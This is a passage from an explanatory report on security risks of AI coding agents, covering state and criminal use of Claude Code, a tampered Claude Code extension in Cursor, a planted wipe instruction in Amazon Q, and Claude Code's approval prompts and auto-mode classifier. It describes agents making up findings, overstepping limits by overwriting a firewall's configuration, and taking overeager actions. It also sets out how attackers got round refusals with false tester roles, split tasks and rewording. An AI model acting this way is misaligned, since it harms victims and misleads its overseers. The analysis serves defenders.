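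Reducing the risk may not require a full redesign. The harness tracks which connectors have supplied text and which tool the model is requesting, so it could require approval for the first command after the model has read a calendar or mailbox. In a coding agent, this rule would constantly interrupt people, because reading a ticket and then running tests is the normal job. An office assistant seldom has a good reason to run a command after reading a calendar, so the approval prompt would cause little disruption.

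Anthropic's reply is mostly fair to a developer who installed a command tool, understood it and turned off its prompts, but much less fair to the non-technical staff whom Anthropic encouraged to install extensions. An administrator is better placed than either to notice a bad combination, and Anthropic provides a list of approved extensions for this purpose. The list is off by default, so employees can install anything in the registry until an owner turns it on. A company whose office staff don't need to run commands can turn on the list and exclude tools like Desktop Commander.

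## When intruders run the coding agent themselves

The GitHub and calendar attacks depended on a model mistaking planted text for an instruction. An intruder who operates the agent directly doesn't need that mistake, because the model receives the intruder's words as the user's request. A filter for planted instructions therefore won't detect them. Some attackers run a coding agent on their own machines and use it to attack companies, while others break into a company and use the agent they find there.

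Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) disclosed the best-known operation in which attackers ran their own agents. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and assessed it as Chinese state-sponsored. It detected the group in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping the operation while banning accounts and notifying affected organisations. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* put the number of breached organisations at 30 or more, confusing targets with victims.

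### What was ordinary and what the group added

| Part | Where it came from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic's ordinary product | Ran the agent loop: chose commands, read the results, wrote up findings |
| Sub-agents, extra instances of the agent that each take one piece of the work | Claude Code | Worked on several tasks and targets at once |
| MCP | The open standard, with servers set up by the group | Connected Claude to a browser, remote machines and security tools |
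| Network scanners, password crackers and similar tools | Mostly open-source software that professional testers use | Did the technical probing |
| A false role | The group | Presented the attack as a defensive test |
| Tasks split into small parts | The group | Made each request look legitimate by itself |
| A control program | The group | Tracked progress, moved each attack from stage to stage, combined results across sessions |

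The group used Claude Code with tools connected through MCP, much as the developer with the failing sign-in test did, but with a network scanner in place of the ticket tracker. The group needed little custom malware.

The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. This worked because companies do hire outsiders to attack their systems, and an authorised test uses many of the same commands as a crime. The model has no way to check whether a contract permits the attack. Splitting the work among sub-agents then hid what still looked suspicious. A sub-agent asked only to check whether a password works gets no sign that another sub-agent has just stolen it.

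Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the control program was the hardest part of the system to build and that humans built it.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later compared GTG-1002 with other attackers that Anthropic had banned. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The median attacker used 16, but several that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30. The comparison suggests that GTG-1002 stood out for how it chained ordinary techniques together. Anthropic also gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, but this adds little because the score already includes Anthropic's judgement of how much the model contributed.

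### How much people still did

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, testing weaknesses, trying stolen credentials and sorting data. It bases the estimate on the volume and pace of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved a few steps:

- moving from reconnaissance to an actual attack;
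- using stolen credentials to reach further systems;
- deciding which data to take and keep.

Anthropic gives two examples with times. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. Even if the person took the longest time in each range and Claude the shortest, the person contributed one-seventh of the total:

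10 / (60 + 10) = 20 / (120 + 20) ≈ 14%.

The examples fit the estimate, but neither includes the labour of building the control program. An ordinary network scanner also runs for hours without supervision, so a large share of machine work isn't new. A better measure would be how many people the group would have needed without Claude. Klein put that at about ten, though CyberScoop doesn't report how Klein reached the number. Klein also said that the operation still needed a human operator.

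One reason was that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. Anthropic found that it claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and that it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every claimed result, which slowed them down. They used the approval points as much for this checking as for supervision.

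A company shouldn't count on these errors for protection. In April and May 2026, operators of the Aurora ransomware used Cursor's agent, running a Claude Sonnet model, against ten victims. Researchers at Gambit Security found that most commands failed on the first attempt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. The operators and the agent revised the commands and tried again, and some then worked. Failed attempts do little to hinder an attacker unless somebody at the victim notices them.

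### Doubts about Anthropic's evidence

Critics complained mainly that outsiders could verify very little of the account. Threat reports normally list indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other companies can search for in their own records, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were all off the shelf and detections for them already existed. An attack specialist known as djnn objected that Anthropic hadn't named the tools or explained how a company could recognise an AI agent in its network, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. A more open account was possible, since the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier for a different group that it believed was using language models.

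Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those organisations, but everyone else still has to take Anthropic's word. Jen Easterly, former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the operation but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to intervene.

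Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic benefits when people take its warnings seriously, and Meta had an interest in open models, but neither interest is enough to determine whether the intrusions happened.

The attribution to China rests partly on evidence that Anthropic has kept private. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of known Chinese groups, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, which Klein treated as circumstantial evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model, and suggested that they wanted publicity. Claude may also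 have been the best tool available. Anthropic has since reported that Russian spies used Claude too, which makes the choice seem less strange.

These criticisms weaken the attribution and the percentages more than they weaken the basic claim that a coding agent can carry out much of an intrusion. Better evidence for that claim came in 2026 from logs that other attackers left behind.

### Logs from other attackers

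In June 2026, researchers at OALABS published findings from more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions run by one attacker. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker had put the agents on someone else's server, whose owner discovered the intrusion and gave the researchers the entire working folder. The evidence came from the server's owner rather than an AI company, and it includes the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and records of the breaches of at least 14 companies.

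This attacker was not a professional state hacker, and once asked Claude to edit a résumé containing the attacker's full name. Many of the prompts were vague, such as "recon this", and Claude supplied the missing steps. The logs contain no evidence that the attacker made money from the stolen data.

The false role was enough here too. The attacker usually claimed to be doing authorised testing or security research. Claude recorded nine policy violations across the sessions and Codex recorded one, mostly when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data. The attacker got around most of these blocks by rewording the request. Ten in a thousand isn't a refusal rate for attacks, because some sessions were harmless.

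Gambit found a clearer example in a suspected ransomware operator's use of Claude Code against six organisations in late June 2026. In one intrusion, Claude correctly refused to continue because it was working on a live system and nobody had confirmed permission. The refusal did not carry over when the operator started a new session and claimed to have permission, and Claude complied, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026).

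Stricter refusals would also block honest testers, who make the same claim truthfully. OALABS expects such refusals to hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to older or less restrictive models. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now routes higher-risk requests that could serve attack or defence through a programme for verified security professionals. This verification should be harder to fake than a claim in a prompt, though an intruder who steals a verified user's account or key could gain the same access.

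The same ransomware operator's agent also made a mistake at an Australian energy utility. Claude tried to change the firewall's settings and, when the requests failed, downloaded the whole configuration, edited it and uploaded the result. The firewall then became unreachable. As at PocketOS, the agent responded to an obstacle by trying something more drastic. Such an outage harms the victim even if the intruder wanted to avoid it to stay unnoticed.

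Some criminals use coding agents much as other developers do. In April 2026, The DFIR Report documented an exposed server belonging to an operation with more than 900 successful attacks. Software other than the coding agent carried out those attacks. Claude Code helped the operator understand and repair that software, a member of the research team told iTnews (*Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*). Finding an agent on an attacker's machine is therefore weak evidence that the agent carried out the attacks.

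### How far the method has spread

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code, and 69% had used AI to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used AI for lateral movement, or getting from one compromised machine to others. GTG-1002 was therefore unusual for that year. The sample covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it can't show how common such attacks are overall.

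By September 2026, Anthropic believed that GTG-1002's way of working had reached every class of attacker it investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points to public attack frameworks that now supply much of what GTG-1002 had to build. The report describes these operations, among others:

| Who | Reach | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Handled much of the operation, from phishing to sorting stolen data |
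| A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for extortion | About 200 customers of one software provider lost data | Nearly all the work in extracting login tokens for more than 40 companies |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for software flaws and collected information while the operators were away |
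| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Examined targets, reviewed code and checked findings |

Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so the table can't show how widespread this misuse is. It does show that a lone hacktivist and a state espionage group could organise their work in similar ways. People still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to profit. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

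The attacks mostly used familiar methods, including stolen credentials, phishing and exploiting unpatched systems, and the main change was speed. In one case, an intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in roughly three hours, too fast for a security team that reviews alerts each morning to catch.

Google's threat researchers reported that a criminal group used several agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials within six hours of breaking into a company's cloud systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. They also saw a China-linked group try to build an automated attack framework with Google's Gemini, but the article doesn't report that it worked. According to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows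 and macOS* (2026), the security company Acronis described one operator who directed more than ten AI models through chat apps.

All these attackers used their own agents, or used someone else's without permission, so a company can be a target even if it has never installed one. Banning Claude Code from its offices would not protect a company from GTG-1002.

### The company's own agent as the intruder's tool

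An agent installed inside a company creates a different risk, because it may give an intruder a ready tool with local access. The security company Darktrace demonstrated this in *Living off the AI*, a laboratory test published in November 2026. The test began after the hard part of a normal intrusion, with the attacker already in control of a developer's machine. Claude Code was installed on the machine, and a usable Claude API key was stored there, as credentials often are on developers' machines.

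The researchers set Claude Code to run without approval prompts and gave it nine tasks in plain English. The agent explored a simulated company network, found employee names and a password in an openly readable file store, and worked out which account the password belonged to. It then used that account to take a 1 GB file. The operator could state a goal and let the model choose the commands, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*.

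The test used no flaw in Claude's platform, so Darktrace told Anthropic about it before publication only as a courtesy. Darktrace had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack and had not reproduced it on another company's platform. The test shows that the technique can work, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere, because the test covered only nine jobs on a network that Darktrace built.

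Intruders have used installed AI applications in simpler ways, though. The security company Elastic described two cases in a report based on confirmed intrusions and research from April to September 2026. In one, an attacker with remote access to a Windows computer used its Claude Code extension to prepare tools and contact an outside server. In the other, commands run through the ChatGPT desktop application on a Mac read an internal document about company infrastructure and then opened the user's saved passwords. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) notes that neither case establishes a flaw in the applications.

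An intruder who controls a computer can run commands on it without an agent, so the agent's contribution is easy to exaggerate. Elastic's cases don't show that the attackers would have failed without one. But an agent can supply skills that an intruder lacks, as the OALABS logs suggest, and it may already be connected to the company's mail and documents. It also disguises the intruder's activity. Mike Nichols, a security executive at Elastic, said that an agent under an attacker's control "looks exactly like the employee who installed it".

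An intruder can also steal a coding agent or its keys and use them elsewhere. The attacker in the OALABS logs used a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer and had other stolen copies in storage. Anthropic found that one of the keys stolen by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates was used in attacks on other organisations for about three weeks. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. When a stolen key is used, its owner pays for the computing and the activity appears under the owner's name.

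### Which credentials reduce the exposure

Darktrace's test depended on a standard API key, which could reach the platform feature through which the researchers directed Claude Code. Credentials issued through OAuth, a standard in which a user signs in and the program receives a token with limited rights, could not. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, recommends OAuth, or a link to the company's own login system, wherever the platform allows it. Where a program has to use a key, Bazalgette advises companies to:

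- make it expire as soon as is practical;
- restrict what it can reach;
- keep it out of environment variables, command histories and settings files.

Short-lived keys and OAuth both have limits. In 27 confirmed cases of password-stealing malware that Elastic examined, attackers logged in an average of eight minutes after infection. A key that expires after an hour would usually still work then, so a short lifetime does more to limit how long a thief can stay than to keep the thief out. OAuth removes the route that Darktrace used, but an intruder could still take over an OAuth session, though Bazalgette considers that harder. OAuth probably wouldn't stop someone who operates the agent on the employee's screen, because the agent is already signed in.

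According to DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*, Elastic recommends keeping an inventory of approved AI applications and checking what those applications do. The inventory can reveal an agent that the company didn't know about, but it won't flag an intruder using an approved one. Behavior checks might catch that intruder, but they would also raise false alarms, especially with coding agents, which run many different commands in their normal work.

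## How the Cursor breach spread a tampered coding extension

Companies can also install an agent that someone has already altered. On 29 October 2026, developers who installed or updated the Claude Code extension in the code editor Cursor may have received a copy that tried to give an attacker remote access to their computers. Cursor's marketplace offered the altered copy for about 11 hours, to at most 5,000 users. These developers hadn't been careless, since they got a well-known extension from the marketplace built into their editor.

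Most of what is known comes from Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November. In it, Cursor traces the attack to Fireworks AI, a supplier that ran AI models for the company.

### How one key led to the next

Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a cloud store that the two companies used to share data. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker obtained it. The attacker then used each credential to reach a place where another was stored.

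| What the attacker used | What it opened | What the attacker found or did there |
|---|---|---|
| The key issued to Fireworks | A read-only store of recorded coding-agent sessions | Found credentials that Cursor had failed to remove from the recordings |
| Those credentials | Some of Cursor's business tools | Found archived source code, support e-mails, usage figures, summaries of agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team |
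| A credential from Cursor's internal data | The cache that supplied files to the extension marketplace | Placed altered copies of Claude Code |

The first store was read-only. Lazzaroni (2026) points out in *Cursor victime d’une cyberattaque* that this setting stops people from changing files but not from copying them. A reviewer who treats read access as the lower risk would have approved this key.

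The attacker could alter another company's extension but not Cursor's own editor, because Cursor builds and ships the editor from a separate system that the attacker never reached. Customers' code repositories were also unaffected.

Fireworks discovered the misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October and suffered a second breach through a cloud provider on 24 October. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. Uber and the workspace company Notion also traced thefts of their data to Fireworks. The security engineer David (2026) notes in *Fireworks AI Breach* that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind all three cases, and that Fireworks hasn't explained how the attacker first got its credentials.

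Cursor's reaction time is hard to judge because the company doesn't say when it was warned. By David's timeline, Uber heard from its supplier on 9 October and cut the data connections, while Notion heard only on 2 November. If Cursor heard when Uber did, it had almost three weeks to act before the attacker altered the extension, but if it heard when Notion did, the warning came too late. Cursor says its monitoring detected the intruder but doesn't say when.

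### Why recorded sessions contain secrets

A trace, or recording of an agent session, can contain everything that entered the model's context. If the sign-in test from the first section had failed because of a wrong database password, the agent would probably have opened the settings file that contains the password, and the trace would then include a copy. The company may store that copy as ordinary usage data, even though it guards the original as a secret.

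Agents also come across secrets that have nothing to do with their task. PocketOS's agent found its Railway token in an unrelated file, so a full trace of that session would probably have included the token and a request showing that it worked. Users add more secrets by pasting keys into their prompts.

Cursor's exposed traces came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps a user's prompts and code out of this kind of store. Cursor was allowed to train models on these traces. Cursor says that fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed and less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. The exposed data was still enough for the attacker to continue.

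Cursor doesn't explain how credentials from agent sessions gave access to its own business tools. Its engineers presumably use Cursor, so the simplest explanation is that some of the traces came from their sessions.

### What retention and redaction would have changed

The traces dated mostly from 2025, so most were more than nine months old when Fireworks found its breach on 6 October 2026. If Cursor had deleted traces after 90 days, the attacker would have found the store mostly empty. Deleting traces is a problem for a company that wants the data for training, but Cursor could have kept its own copy somewhere that Fireworks' key didn't open.

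The age of the traces also means at least one credential had probably gone unreplaced for months. If Cursor had replaced its credentials every six months, most of those in the 2025 traces would have been useless, even with the traces still in the store.

A company can enforce retention limits only on copies it controls. Under its contract with Notion, Fireworks would keep none of Notion's data, but the service Notion used kept it anyway, according to HeadTopics' *Notion AIデータ漏洩で法人向けZDRプランでもリスク*, a Japanese news summary. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers took chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

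Redaction, the removal of secrets from a recording, seems to have worked for most of Cursor's traces, since only a small number still contained credentials. But a filter that catches 99.9% of a million secrets still misses 1,000, and an attacker may need only one. Filters usually look for familiar patterns, so they easily miss a password in an ordinary sentence. GitHub's scanner had similarly failed to recognise the keys in the Copilot agent's file.

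The filter's timing also matters. After the breach, Cursor expanded its scanning for secrets across code repositories and other internal data, but this scanning can only find secrets that someone has already stored. Filtering each trace before saving it would leave fewer to find. Some will always get through, so the most dependable protection is probably to make credentials expire, so that any the filter misses soon stop working.

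### What the altered extension did

The attacker altered two versions of the extension, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, and the rest looked like the normal product, according to an analysis by the Mac security firm Phorion, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The code sent the attacker details of the computer and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys or passwords. The names would show the attacker which computers were most worth searching.

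The code also tried to set up a remote login that would keep working after the user closed the editor. According to Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October, this failed on most computers because the extension lacked the necessary administrator rights. Phorion warned that Macs that already had remote login switched on were still at risk. Uninstalling the extension might leave the added files running, so Cursor published clean-up scripts and indicators for recognising infected machines.

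At most 5,000 users received the altered copies. Lazzaroni notes that Cursor hasn't disclosed how many computers ran the code.

Phorion and Cursor disagree about where the tampered package was. Phorion said it had found the package on Open VSX, the public registry that supplies extensions to Cursor and several other editors. Cursor later said that the package was never on Open VSX and that the attacker had changed only Cursor's cached copies. Cursor's account is more likely to be right because it had two more weeks to investigate and could inspect the cache directly. If so, users of other editors that rely on Open VSX were not exposed.

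Claude Code's model played no part in this attack. The attacker could have altered any popular extension, and an extension can steal an agent's keys without using the agent. Paz's *CursorJacking* reports that any extension installed in Cursor could read the API keys and login tokens that the editor stored on the computer. Cursor replied that users are responsible for deciding what they trust, and it had not changed how it stored the keys and tokens when Paz published the finding.

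### The destructive instruction in Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker tried to turn Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, against its users. The assistant's extension for the editor Visual Studio Code had close to a million installations. In its security bulletin, Amazon blamed a GitHub token in the project's build configuration that had too much access. The attacker used the token to add a file to the extension's public source code, and Amazon's automated release process included the file in version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

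The added code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent and instruct it to wipe the user's files and delete cloud resources. It never worked, because the code that should have passed the instruction to the agent contained a syntax error. Amazon released a clean version on 24 July and said the attack had affected no customer resources.

The attacker reportedly claimed that the error was deliberate and the aim was to embarrass Amazon. Nobody can check that claim, and either way Amazon didn't prevent the damage. As at Cline seven months later, access to the build pipeline gave the attacker access to every user's computer.

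The two attacks show how tampered code differs from tampered instructions.

| | Altered code, as in the Claude Code extension | Altered instructions, as in Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|
| What carries out the attack | The computer, following the code as written | The model, interpreting a request |
| What has to go right for the attacker | The editor loads the extension, and the code has the rights it needs | The agent starts, has suitable access, and the model complies |
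| How it copes with different computers | Only in ways the attacker programmed | The agent can look around and choose its own commands |
| What a reviewer would see | Unfamiliar code and connections | Ordinary sentences, perhaps in a file full of legitimate instructions |

Altered code is more predictable than instructions to the model, so it is usually the better choice for an attacker who knows exactly what to do. Instructions are easier to write, and the model can adapt them to a computer the attacker has never seen, but it may also refuse them or get them wrong. The Amazon Q attack combined the two, but its code failed, so the attack doesn't show whether the model would have followed the instructions.

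After an earlier incident, Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced automatic scanning of new extensions for malicious code and embedded secrets at publication. This scan would not have caught the altered files at Cursor, because the attacker put them into a cache downstream of that check. A scanner built to find malicious code might also miss an instruction in plain English.

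### Why project settings act as code

A project folder usually holds settings for the editor and the agent alongside the source code. One setting may name the program that checks the code's style, and another may give the command that starts an MCP server. The editor or agent runs whatever these settings specify, so changing a setting can have the same effect as changing the program itself, even though the file looks like a list of preferences.

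In *IDEsaster*, published in December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk reported more than 30 flaws of this kind in over ten AI coding products, and 24 of the flaws received CVE identifiers. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in tools.) Typically, planted text leads the agent to use a permitted tool, such as one that edits files, and the edit then triggers an older editor feature that leaks data or runs a program.

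Editors had these features long before they had agents. Their makers reasonably assumed that only the developer would change the settings, but now an agent that reads strangers' text can change them too. Restricting an agent's commands does little to protect a company if the agent can freely edit the settings that control which commands the editor runs.

All the products Marzouk tested were vulnerable, which suggests that the cause was a shared assumption and not one vendor's carelessness. The result doesn't show how often attackers used the flaws. Vendors can fix individual cases by requiring approval before an agent edits a settings file, but they first have to work out which files count as settings files. Anthropic responded to the finding about Claude Code with a warning in its documentation.

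### How long trust in a folder lasts

Many coding products ask whether the user trusts a folder before they apply its settings. In earlier versions of Claude Code, however, just opening a malicious project could send the user's API key to an attacker's server before that question appeared, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*. Anthropic had fixed the reported flaws by version 2.0.65.

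Even if a coding tool first asks the user whether to trust a folder, the folder may change afterward. A developer might trust a project on Monday and download a colleague's changes, including a new settings file, on Tuesday. In August 2026, the cybersecurity training company Immersive Labs and Anthropic disagreed about whether trusting a folder in Claude Code also covers files that arrive later.

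It can be reasonable to keep trusting a project after it changes. Developers download changes several times a day, and if each one triggered an approval prompt, they would soon approve without reading. The prompts might also add little protection, because someone who can change a project's settings can often change its source code too, which the developer will probably run anyway.

But developers can judge only what is in the folder when they decide whether to trust it, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for trusting a file that doesn't exist yet. They may also download an outsider's proposed changes specifically to inspect them before running anything. If the settings take effect as soon as the agent starts, the inspection comes too late.

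Cursor has already faced a narrower version of this problem. BeyondMachines' *Cursor IDE vulnerability enables persistent code execution through AI plugin trust bypass* describes a 2025 flaw, nicknamed MCPoison, in how the editor trusted a project's MCP settings. After a user approved a connector, Cursor did not ask for approval again when someone changed what the connector ran. Since version 1.3, Cursor asks again after each change.

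That seems a good rule for trusted folders as well. The product could ask again only when a file that can start a program or widen the agent's permissions has changed, and show the user what changed. Such files change much less often than source code, so the extra questions should be bearable. The rule would still depend on the vendor listing every such file, and *IDEsaster* gives some reason to doubt that it would.

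### What a company can check

Installing extensions only from official sources would not have helped in either case, because Cursor's own marketplace served one altered extension and Amazon published the other. Companies often give staff this advice, and it is sensible, but other checks would have helped in these cases.

| Check | Altered Claude Code extension | Amazon Q release |
|---|---|---|
| Wait two weeks before installing a new version | Would have avoided it | Would have avoided it |
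| Pin a version number | Helps only if the company already has a clean copy | Helps if the pinned version is older than 1.84.0 |
| Compare the file's fingerprint with the publisher's | Would have revealed the change | Would have found nothing wrong, because the official file was the altered one |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. Checking the version number doesn't offer this protection, because an attacker can replace the contents and keep the number, as happened at Cursor. A company that had pinned version 2.1.313 and installed it on a new laptop that morning could still have received the altered copy. Keeping approved files in the company's own store would solve this.

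Waiting is also risky because new versions fix flaws, including the one that sent out API keys before the trust warning. A company could delay routine updates but let a security fix through early once someone has matched it to the vendor's advisory. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* recommends that the teams who use these tools take the main responsibility for them, with guidance from the security department. Those teams are more likely to know which updates they need, but delays also frustrate them the most.

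BeyondMachines advises reviewing a project's MCP configuration as carefully as critical code. The same should apply to an agent's rule files and to any editor setting that specifies a program to run. A company can set its code-hosting service to require a second person's approval whenever one of these files changes. That wouldn't catch a change the agent makes on a developer's own computer, where only the product can prompt for approval.

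Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* advises companies to limit what each key given to a supplier can access, monitor how the supplier uses it and replace it regularly. Since the breach, Cursor has also limited its suppliers' keys to certain networks where possible. This would stop a thief using a key from another network, but not one working from inside the supplier's systems, and the attacker did reach Fireworks' development machines on 24 October.

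Regular replacement is too slow once someone has stolen a key. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz traced two keys stolen in a wave of attacks on at least 14 AI platforms that autumn. Someone tested each key within 30 minutes, but heavy use began only on the fourth day for one and after seven days for the other. Charges on the two keys exceeded $100,000 at list prices. Replacing the keys within a day would have avoided nearly all of those charges, though a day is ample time for an attacker to copy a store of files. Cursor eventually replaced every credential in use on its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had seen. Replacing them all is a lot of work, but it makes a company less likely to overlook one, as Cline had done.

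## Claude Code's approval prompts, automatic mode and sandbox

Replacing credentials limits the damage after a theft, but a coding agent's own controls act earlier. Some determine whether an action may run, and others limit what it can reach while running. Claude Code has both kinds, and Anthropic has published detailed figures on how often they fail.

### What happens to a proposed action

The session's permission mode determines how the harness handles each tool call the model requests. The table is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

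| Mode | What runs without a question | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user approves or refuses each one |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing project files, and common file commands within the project | The user approves or refuses each one |
| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that a classifier approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
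| Auto | Reading and editing project files | A classifier allows or blocks each one |
| Don't ask | Reading, and actions on a list written in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few, such as deleting the home folder, still bring up a prompt or a refusal |

Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in Visual Studio Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this in a check on 12 November. Manual mode was the default for everyone until August 2026. It is still the default for scripted runs and for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. A scripted run usually has nobody to ask, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the company has arranged another way to approve it.

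In auto mode, each action goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

1. The harness checks the user's and company's saved rules. An allow rule lets the action run, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule brings up a prompt.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder needs no review.
3. A second language model, the classifier, judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and most calls to connectors.
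4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Auto mode makes some exceptions to these steps. It ignores saved rules that allow any command in a programming language such as Python, because many users have such a rule and it would let nearly everything bypass the classifier. It also sends edits to settings files that can act as code to the classifier, even when the files are inside the project. Anthropic's list of these files includes the settings folders of several editors and the file that names a project's MCP servers.

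A deny rule applies in every mode, even bypass. If a user types "don't push" in the conversation, the classifier will also block a push, but the instruction can be lost when a long session is summarized. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness enforces, unlike the written rules at PocketOS. However, a deny rule matches commands as written, so it can miss a different command with the same effect.

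### How often people say yes

Manual mode would be a strong control if people read the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they see so many prompts. The approval rate alone can't establish that, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve most of them.

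Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

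The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer reviewing a command for the company's live database would probably read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low for the cases that matter most. Anthropic also published the study to justify changing its default. But the artificial conditions don't easily explain the drop over a session, because they were the same throughout.

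The results also suggest that a tired human reviewer catches few of the dangerous commands that a classifier misses. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of them, about 5%. People seem to do better with fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests, though they may reject a plan only because they want a different design.

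### How Anthropic measured the classifier

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. The harness removes Claude's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removes tool results so that text planted in a file can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans those results for planted instructions and adds a warning before Claude reads them. However, if Claude cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell without the tool results whether Claude looked it up or guessed.

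A quick first stage errs towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about the actions the first one flags and clears most of the false alarms. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| What Anthropic measured | Sample | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
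| Data theft missed | 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20 but lets more than twice as many harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is the figure most relevant to accidents like the one at PocketOS, but also the least certain. Nine misses in 52 cases give a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed.

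In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but overestimated what the user had permitted. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't given permission to overwrite the code's shared history. More training on dangerous commands may not help much, because the difficulty is working out what the user meant.

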